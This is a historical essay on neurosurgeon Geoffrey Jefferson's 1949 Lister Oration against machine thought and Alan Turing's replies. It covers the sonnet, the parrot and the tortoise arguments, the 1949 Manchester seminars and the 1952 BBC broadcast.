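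For a neurosurgeon this was more serious than a newspaper headline, because a scientist of high reputation was now comparing the nervous system with a machine in some detail, and other doctors were taking notice. Husbands and Holland, in *The Ratio Club*, describe a dining club that started a few months after *Cybernetics* appeared, where young neurobiologists met engineers and mathematicians to discuss such questions. Its founder, John Bates, was a neurologist at the National Hospital in London, where Jefferson had held his honorary post. *Cybernetics* alarmed some readers, including an American reviewer who called its implications "tremendous, even terrifying", under the headline "Devaluing the human brain". Jefferson called the book "entertaining", perhaps not entirely as a compliment.

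### What Jefferson knew of the computer group

In the printed lecture, Jefferson thanked Williams for his assistance and credited Wiener's book for information, but he didn't mention Turing. Williams's assistance is the only contact between Jefferson and the Manchester computer group before 9 June 1949 for which there is direct evidence.

Williams was a cautious guide. He later said that he had only ever been interested in computers, not in computing. Geoff Tootill, who worked on the 1948 machine with him and Kilburn, recalled that all three disliked the word "memory" because it encouraged talk of "machines that think". Jefferson noticed this caution and wrote that most of the builders claimed no more than an analogy with the brain, and that Williams did not claim even that.

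The mathematicians would have told Jefferson something different. Newman's wife, Lyn Irvine, wrote to a friend that June about listening to her husband and Turing chatting in the garden. Newman hoped to teach the machine to see a joke. Turing talked about a stage at which "we shan't understand how it does it", which she found disturbing. If Williams was Jefferson's main informant, as the acknowledgement suggests, Jefferson learned about the machine from the people in the project who were least inclined to compare it with a brain.

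Historians nevertheless suspect that Jefferson knew of Turing. Gonçalves points out that Wiener cites Turing several times in *Cybernetics*. According to HistoryofMedicine.com's entry on the lecture, *The mind of mechanical man*, Jefferson probably knew of Turing's work. It would be surprising if he had heard nothing about a colleague at the same university who held such views, but this is a guess. He called Turing a friend in 1960, but the friendship may have begun after the lecture.

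They are first recorded together at a philosophy seminar at Manchester on 27 October 1949. Notes from the seminar, later published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, record no exchange between the two. Both attended another discussion that December, which a neighbour of Newman's described in a Christmas note to the American neurologist Warren McCulloch. Jonathan Swinton found the note and printed it in a blog post, *Manchester minds and MIT ones*.

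### The Lister Oration

Jefferson won the Royal College of Surgeons' Lister Medal for 1948. The College gives the medal for contributions to surgical science, in memory of Joseph Lister, the pioneer of antiseptic surgery. Jefferson marked the award by addressing the College's members (Crosthwaite, 2011, *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*). The *British Medical Journal* printed the lecture in full on 25 June, so it soon reached doctors across the country.

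Jefferson could easily have talked about pituitary tumours or aneurysms, and a year earlier he might have. But since the machine's first run, *Cybernetics* had come out and Turing had moved to Manchester. Jefferson connected his subject to Lister only slightly, by remarking that people in Lister's time had already doubted whether the mind was supernatural.

Jefferson gave the lecture at the College in London, as the offprint that Turing owned confirms. He was still Professor Jefferson then and was knighted a year later. Some accounts get these details wrong. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, places the lecture at Manchester University. *Neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson Discusses the Differences between Computers and the Human Brain*, a page on HistoryofInformation.com, also places it in Manchester and calls him Sir Geoffrey.

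In a 1960 postscript, probably written for his *Selected Papers* of that year, Jefferson called the lecture "a protest against jumping to conclusions". He wrote that people had claimed the machines were much more like the brain than he thought justifiable, and that his was the first paper by a neurologist to deal with them. He may have meant the first in Britain, since McCulloch was already at the centre of American meetings on the same questions.

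Jefferson gave this account of his motives eleven years later and may have tidied them up, but it agrees with what he wrote in 1949. He complained then of being "pushed, gently not roughly pushed" into accepting a great likeness between electronic machines and the nervous system, and warned that badly informed people would "go to great lengths of fantasy".

In the lecture, Jefferson also gave a motive that he left out of this part of the postscript. Like Hartree, he thought the comparison could do harm outside science. He told the surgeons that thinking of people as machines suited "certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and eroded the religious beliefs that had helped to support social conduct. He was speaking four years after the defeat of Nazi Germany and early in the Cold War, so his audience probably did not need him to name the dogmas.

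## Jefferson's case against machine thought and Turing's answers

Jefferson's fear of "political dogmas" gave the surgeons only a reason to hope that machines couldn't think. To argue that they couldn't, he drew on what he knew of speech, glands and nerves. He argued that only people use words to express thoughts of their own, that hormones and emotion shape behaviour along with the brain's wiring, and that a machine could signal a feeling without having it. Early computers ran on wireless valves, the glass components used in radios, and Jefferson told his audience that "we may despair of language" when we hear that valves think. The philosopher Jack Copeland quotes the remark in his introduction to *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a radio discussion in which Jefferson later took part.

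Turing answered Jefferson twice, first briefly to *The Times* the day after the lecture, then at length in the journal *Mind*. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game. In the game, a man and a woman, both out of sight, type answers to an interrogator who tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place, and later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. More than half the paper deals with objections and with how machines might learn, and Turing took one of the objections, "The Argument from Consciousness", from Jefferson's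 lecture.

### Speech and the parrot

Descartes held in 1637 that however well a machine copied a human body, one could expose it by talking to it. Jefferson agreed. He said that a parrot repeats "only what it had been taught" and never uses words to express its own thoughts. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes him as granting that much of what goes on in our heads is wordless, but insisting that we need words for conceptual thinking. Jefferson saw in speech a "sudden and mysterious leap" from the highest animal to man.

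As a neurosurgeon, Jefferson had good evidence that human speech depends on particular brain tissue, since patients with damage to the speech areas lose their ability to use words. But this doesn't show that only such tissue could produce speech.

Turing accepted Descartes's conversational test but disputed the conclusion that a machine would fail it. In the imitation game the interrogator can ask about anything, so a machine that only repeated stock phrases would soon fail. He compared the game to a viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Jefferson and Turing therefore both treated conversation as strong evidence of thought, but disagreed about whether a machine could ever sustain one. Neither could settle the question in 1950, and Turing admitted that the only satisfactory support for his forecast would come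 from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment.

### Hormones and a mechanical tortoise

Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built mechanical tortoises, small robots that responded to light. Jefferson imagined one that also shrank from cold, damp and loud noises. He said a good demonstrator might persuade "the credulous" that it was a real tortoise, but another tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". He argued that because sex hormones produce peculiarities of behaviour and emotion affects thought, nobody could explain animals or people by studying "nervous mechanics in isolation". He added that even the nerve impulse is partly chemical, unlike the purely electrical pulses in a computer.

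This was the most medical of his arguments, and he had treated many patients with tumours of the pituitary, whose hormones control several other glands. But the tortoise example proves less than he wanted, because an engineer could try to add what the toy lacks. To rule out machine thought altogether, Jefferson would have had to show that thinking needs this chemistry and that no machine could copy its effects.

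Turing answered the electrical point without naming Jefferson. He agreed that the nervous system varies continuously while a digital computer moves in separate steps, but he denied that an interrogator could exploit the difference. His example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities and so gave slightly inexact answers. A digital computer could not predict exactly which figure the analyser would print for pi, but it could imitate the analyser by choosing at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a 55 per cent chance of picking 3.14 and smaller chances for the others. Someone who saw only the typed answers would struggle to tell the two machines apart.

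That answers the objection only in principle. Around June 1951, Turing wrote to Beatrice Worsley, a computer pioneer, that the difference between brain and machine was "largely a quantitative matter". He added that imitating a brain might take more storage "than we shall ever have".

Turing conceded more on emotion. He listed enjoying strawberries and cream among the things critics thought no machine could do, and called any attempt to build a machine that enjoyed them "idiotic". But he allowed that this inability would make it harder for a machine and a person to be friends, which is similar to Jefferson's complaint about the tortoise as a companion.

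### The sonnet

In the best-known passage of the lecture, Jefferson said he would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had. A work produced by "the chance fall of symbols" would not count, and the machine would also have to know that it had written the work. Jefferson was asking what would make a machine the equal of a brain. His condition would be far too hard as a test of thinking in general, because most people have never written a sonnet, let alone a concerto.

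*The Times* printed the passage on 10 June under the headline "No Mind for Mechanical Man", and one of its reporters asked the Manchester computing laboratory for a reply. Turing replied that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He did not think even sonnets could be ruled out, though he called the comparison a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet. The *British Medical Journal* said in an editorial that he probably did not mean this "to be taken too seriously".

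The joke was about whether a machine could write a sonnet and didn't address what would make it write one. Turing came closer to that question in 1950, when he imagined a viva voce with a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner says that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the machine replies that a winter's day means a typical one.

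Turing's imagined conversation is a good answer to "the chance fall of symbols", because a machine that picked its words by chance could not defend them. It also defines knowing that one has written a poem in practical terms, as being able to give reasons for the choices in it. It doesn't show that any feeling led to the poem. Turing wrote both sides of the conversation, so he described what good evidence would look like but didn't show that a machine could supply it.

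### Having a feeling and signalling it

Jefferson did not accept a machine's talk about its feelings as evidence that it had any. No mechanism, he said, could feel grief "when its valves fuse", or be "warmed by flattery" or "charmed by sex". It could only "artificially signal" such things, which he called "an easy contrivance". He was right that signalling can be easy. An engineer can wire a lamp to light when a valve fails, and nobody would think the machine was upset. The argument is hard to answer because a critic can dismiss anything further the machine does as more signalling. It is also hard to reconcile with his argument about speech. If using words well reveals a mind, a machine that used them well should count as having one, but Jefferson also required feeling.

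Turing replied that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, the same is true of other people. This leads to solipsism, the view that one can be certain only of one's own mind. People avoid it, he wrote, through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He was sure that Jefferson did not want to be a solipsist and thought he would probably accept the imitation game instead.

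Turing's reply works against anyone who demands certainty, but Jefferson didn't need to demand it. He could say that other people have brains like his, which grew in the same way and respond to the same hormones and injuries, and that he knows from his own case that such a brain can feel. A machine built from valves lacks these similarities, so he had more reason to believe a patient than a machine, even if both used the same words. The weakness of this argument is that it generalises from his own case alone and gives no rule for how similar to a human brain a thing must be.

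Wolfe Mays, a young philosophy lecturer at Manchester, took Jefferson's side. In *Can machines think?*, Mays (1952) argued that we would not give a machine's statement "I feel toothache" the weight we give a person's, and might suspect that the machine contained a gramophone record. Turing had already addressed the gramophone objection, since a recording can't answer unexpected questions. He had no similar answer to the claim that the same words can deserve different degrees of trust.

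Turing complained that whenever someone explained how a machine might do a thing, critics decided that the method was "really rather base" because it was mechanical, and he pointed to Jefferson's "easy contrivance" as an example. The complaint is fair, because Jefferson had decided in advance that any show of feeling by a machine would count for little. But Turing did not claim to explain feeling either. He agreed that consciousness was mysterious and saw "something of a paradox" in any attempt to localise it, but he didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines could think. He may also have had Jefferson in mind when he wrote about localising consciousness, since he owned a copy of Jefferson's essay on where Descartes located the soul.

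### The moral objections

Others shared Jefferson's worry about the effects of the idea. On 14 June a Catholic priest wrote to *The Times* citing *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 satirical novel, in which a writer warns that machines may overtake their makers. The *British Medical Journal* also cited the novel in an editorial published with Jefferson's lecture. According to Gonçalves, both the priest and the journal urged scientists to distance themselves from Turing's research.

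Turing had little patience with this. He wrote that people who found the consequences of thinking machines too dreadful needed "consolation" more than refutation. To those who thought that only people have souls, he replied that God could give one to an elephant if He saw fit, and so perhaps to a machine. Turing did not address Jefferson's own worry. Jefferson had not based his case on the soul, and he feared the harm that could follow, whether or not machines think, if people came to see one another as machines.

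### The Manchester discussions of 1949

On 27 October 1949 the philosopher Dorothy Emmet and Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had become professor of social studies, held a seminar on the mind and the computing machine. Jefferson admitted there that the respiratory system was mechanical, "but not 'Mind'". Much of what he said was clinical, including an argument with the zoologist J. Z. Young about the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Jefferson thought it too coarse to be very useful, though he mentioned that the trace stops when a man has to multiply 13 by 17.

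Newman asked whether the brain might store memories as electric charges, as the Manchester computer did. Jefferson said that nobody knew where the brain's stores were, and that memory remains after a surgeon removes part of the brain. Newman thought there must be a limit to how much could be removed. Jefferson agreed, but asked what the last remaining cells had been doing in the meantime. A computer loses the digits held in any part of its store that fails, so the brain apparently keeps its memories in some other way. This weakens the comparison between brain and computer, but doesn't rule out a machine that thinks by different means.

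The notes contain a short exchange between Jefferson and Turing, although Gonçalves writes in an earlier article that they show none. Turing said that a machine which reached a contradiction could go back and look at what had led to it. Jefferson called this an argument against the machine and asked whether human beings do that kind of thing. "Yes – mathematicians", Turing answered, and someone murmured a doubt about whether mathematicians were human beings. Turing's counterexample was real, but it came from an unusual kind of thinking.

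They met again that December, with Newman, Polanyi, Young and the engineer Williams. J. Yule Bogue, who was there, called it an "amusing evening" and joked that a computer "might have sorted the arguments out a bit". Jefferson later told Turing's mother that Turing and Young came to his house for dinner after a meeting in the philosophy department, and that Turing cycled home after midnight in winter rain. Gonçalves plausibly dates the dinner to the night of the December discussion, because October is not winter, and guesses that Jefferson gave Turing a copy of the lecture that evening.

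### The 1952 broadcast and after

The BBC recorded Jefferson and Turing with Newman and the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite on 10 January 1952, and broadcast the discussion on 14 and 23 January. Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, puts the audience for the first broadcast at about 100,000. Turing began by declining to define thinking. He said the important thing was to separate the properties of a brain that were worth discussing from those that weren't, such as its having "the consistency of cold porridge". He now thought it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance in a test with no questions barred, which was harder than the five-minute test he had described in 1950.

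Turing also suggested that machines might develop emotions as "a sort of by-product of genuine teaching". This was a better reply than any he had given in print to Jefferson's point that signalling emotion is "an easy contrivance", because nobody would have built the signal in. But Turing still had no way to tell whether a machine that had learned to act sad felt sad.

Alan Turing's mother, Sara, recalled in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter of her reissued biography of him, that he bore the brunt of the objections, "particularly those of Sir Geoffrey Jefferson". Newman gave Turing only mild support. Turing told a friend that Jefferson "certainly was rather disappointing".

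Jefferson returned to the subject in a presidential address to the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society in the 1953–54 session. He said that Turing and others believed "we have no right to deny self-consciousness to the machines", because machines can make choices. Turing's argument in *Mind* relied on conversation instead, and Jefferson did not answer Turing's point about other people's minds. By 1960, six years after Turing's death, Jefferson remembered the dispute with some affection. In the postscript quoted in *The mind of mechanical man*, he recalled his friend's idea of a sonnet that another computer might enjoy.

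### Did Jefferson provoke the imitation game?

In his 2019 book on Turing's years in Manchester, Jonathan Swinton wrote that "Jefferson's obtuseness" provoked Turing into inventing the imitation game, though Gonçalves notes that he gave no reasons. Swinton was more careful in his blog post *Manchester minds and MIT ones*, where he wrote only that the obtuseness of one unnamed participant in the October seminar "may well have provoked" Turing's paper. "Obtuse" is a harsh word for Jefferson, since he asked what the remaining brain cells had been doing.

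*Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) traces the imitation game to "Intelligent Machinery", a report Turing wrote in 1948, the year before Jefferson's lecture. In it, Turing proposed that a poor chess player should play from another room against either a second poor player or a set of written rules that someone worked through by hand. He thought the first player might find it hard to tell which he was facing. So Jefferson can't have given Turing the basic idea, though he may have helped to change the game from chess to conversation.

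Gonçalves argues for this change, and calls Jefferson Turing's "primary antagonist". The label fits the 1950 paper, where Turing quotes Hartree mostly to agree with him, but quotes Jefferson to refute him and returns to him under another objection. Turing's copy of the lecture provides physical evidence too. In 2011 the philosopher Darren Abramson described two heavy pencil markings in it, one beside the sonnet passage and the other beside the passage on Descartes and the parrot. Turing used both ideas in his viva voce on the sonnet.

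Jefferson was probably not the only influence on Turing. Polanyi wrote in 1958 that a machine can play routine chess because people can specify the rules. Gonçalves thinks Polanyi had already made this point at the October seminar, which would have made chess look unimpressive as a test. Turing himself had written in 1948 that learning languages would be the most impressive field for a machine, "since it is the most human".

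The claim that Turing brought in gender to answer Jefferson is weaker. Gonçalves points out that Jefferson compared a real tortoise with a mechanical one, and that Turing compared a woman with a machine. A machine that could pass for a woman in conversation would disprove Jefferson's claim that machines would give themselves away by lacking the behaviour that sex hormones produce. Gonçalves presented the link to Jefferson as a conclusion in the earlier article, but by 2024 he wrote that the design "may have been an ironic response".

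The caution is justified. Turing's paper has no tortoise in it, and neither pencil marking is beside the remarks on hormones. Jefferson was discussing peculiarities of behaviour in animals and people, and said nothing about how men and women answer questions. Guessing which hidden player is the woman was already a parlour game, so Turing could have borrowed it without Jefferson's influence. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle, but we can't tell from that whom he was teasing.

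### The sonnet condition now

Language models now write sonnets on request. *The Turing Deception* (2022) includes a model's sonnet about the imitation game, along with a haiku, an ode and a ballad, and several of the poems use almost the same line, "In Turing's game of wit". Models can also answer questions about metre and word choice much as Turing imagined, so writing a sonnet and defending it no longer separates people from machines. People still dispute whether a machine can write one because of something it feels. Madden's *Computers Are Probably Not Conscious, But Nobody Knows Why* traces the argument back to Descartes, as Jefferson did. The view in that title is close to Jefferson's in 1949, when he was sure that the machines felt nothing but had no theory of how a brain comes to feel.
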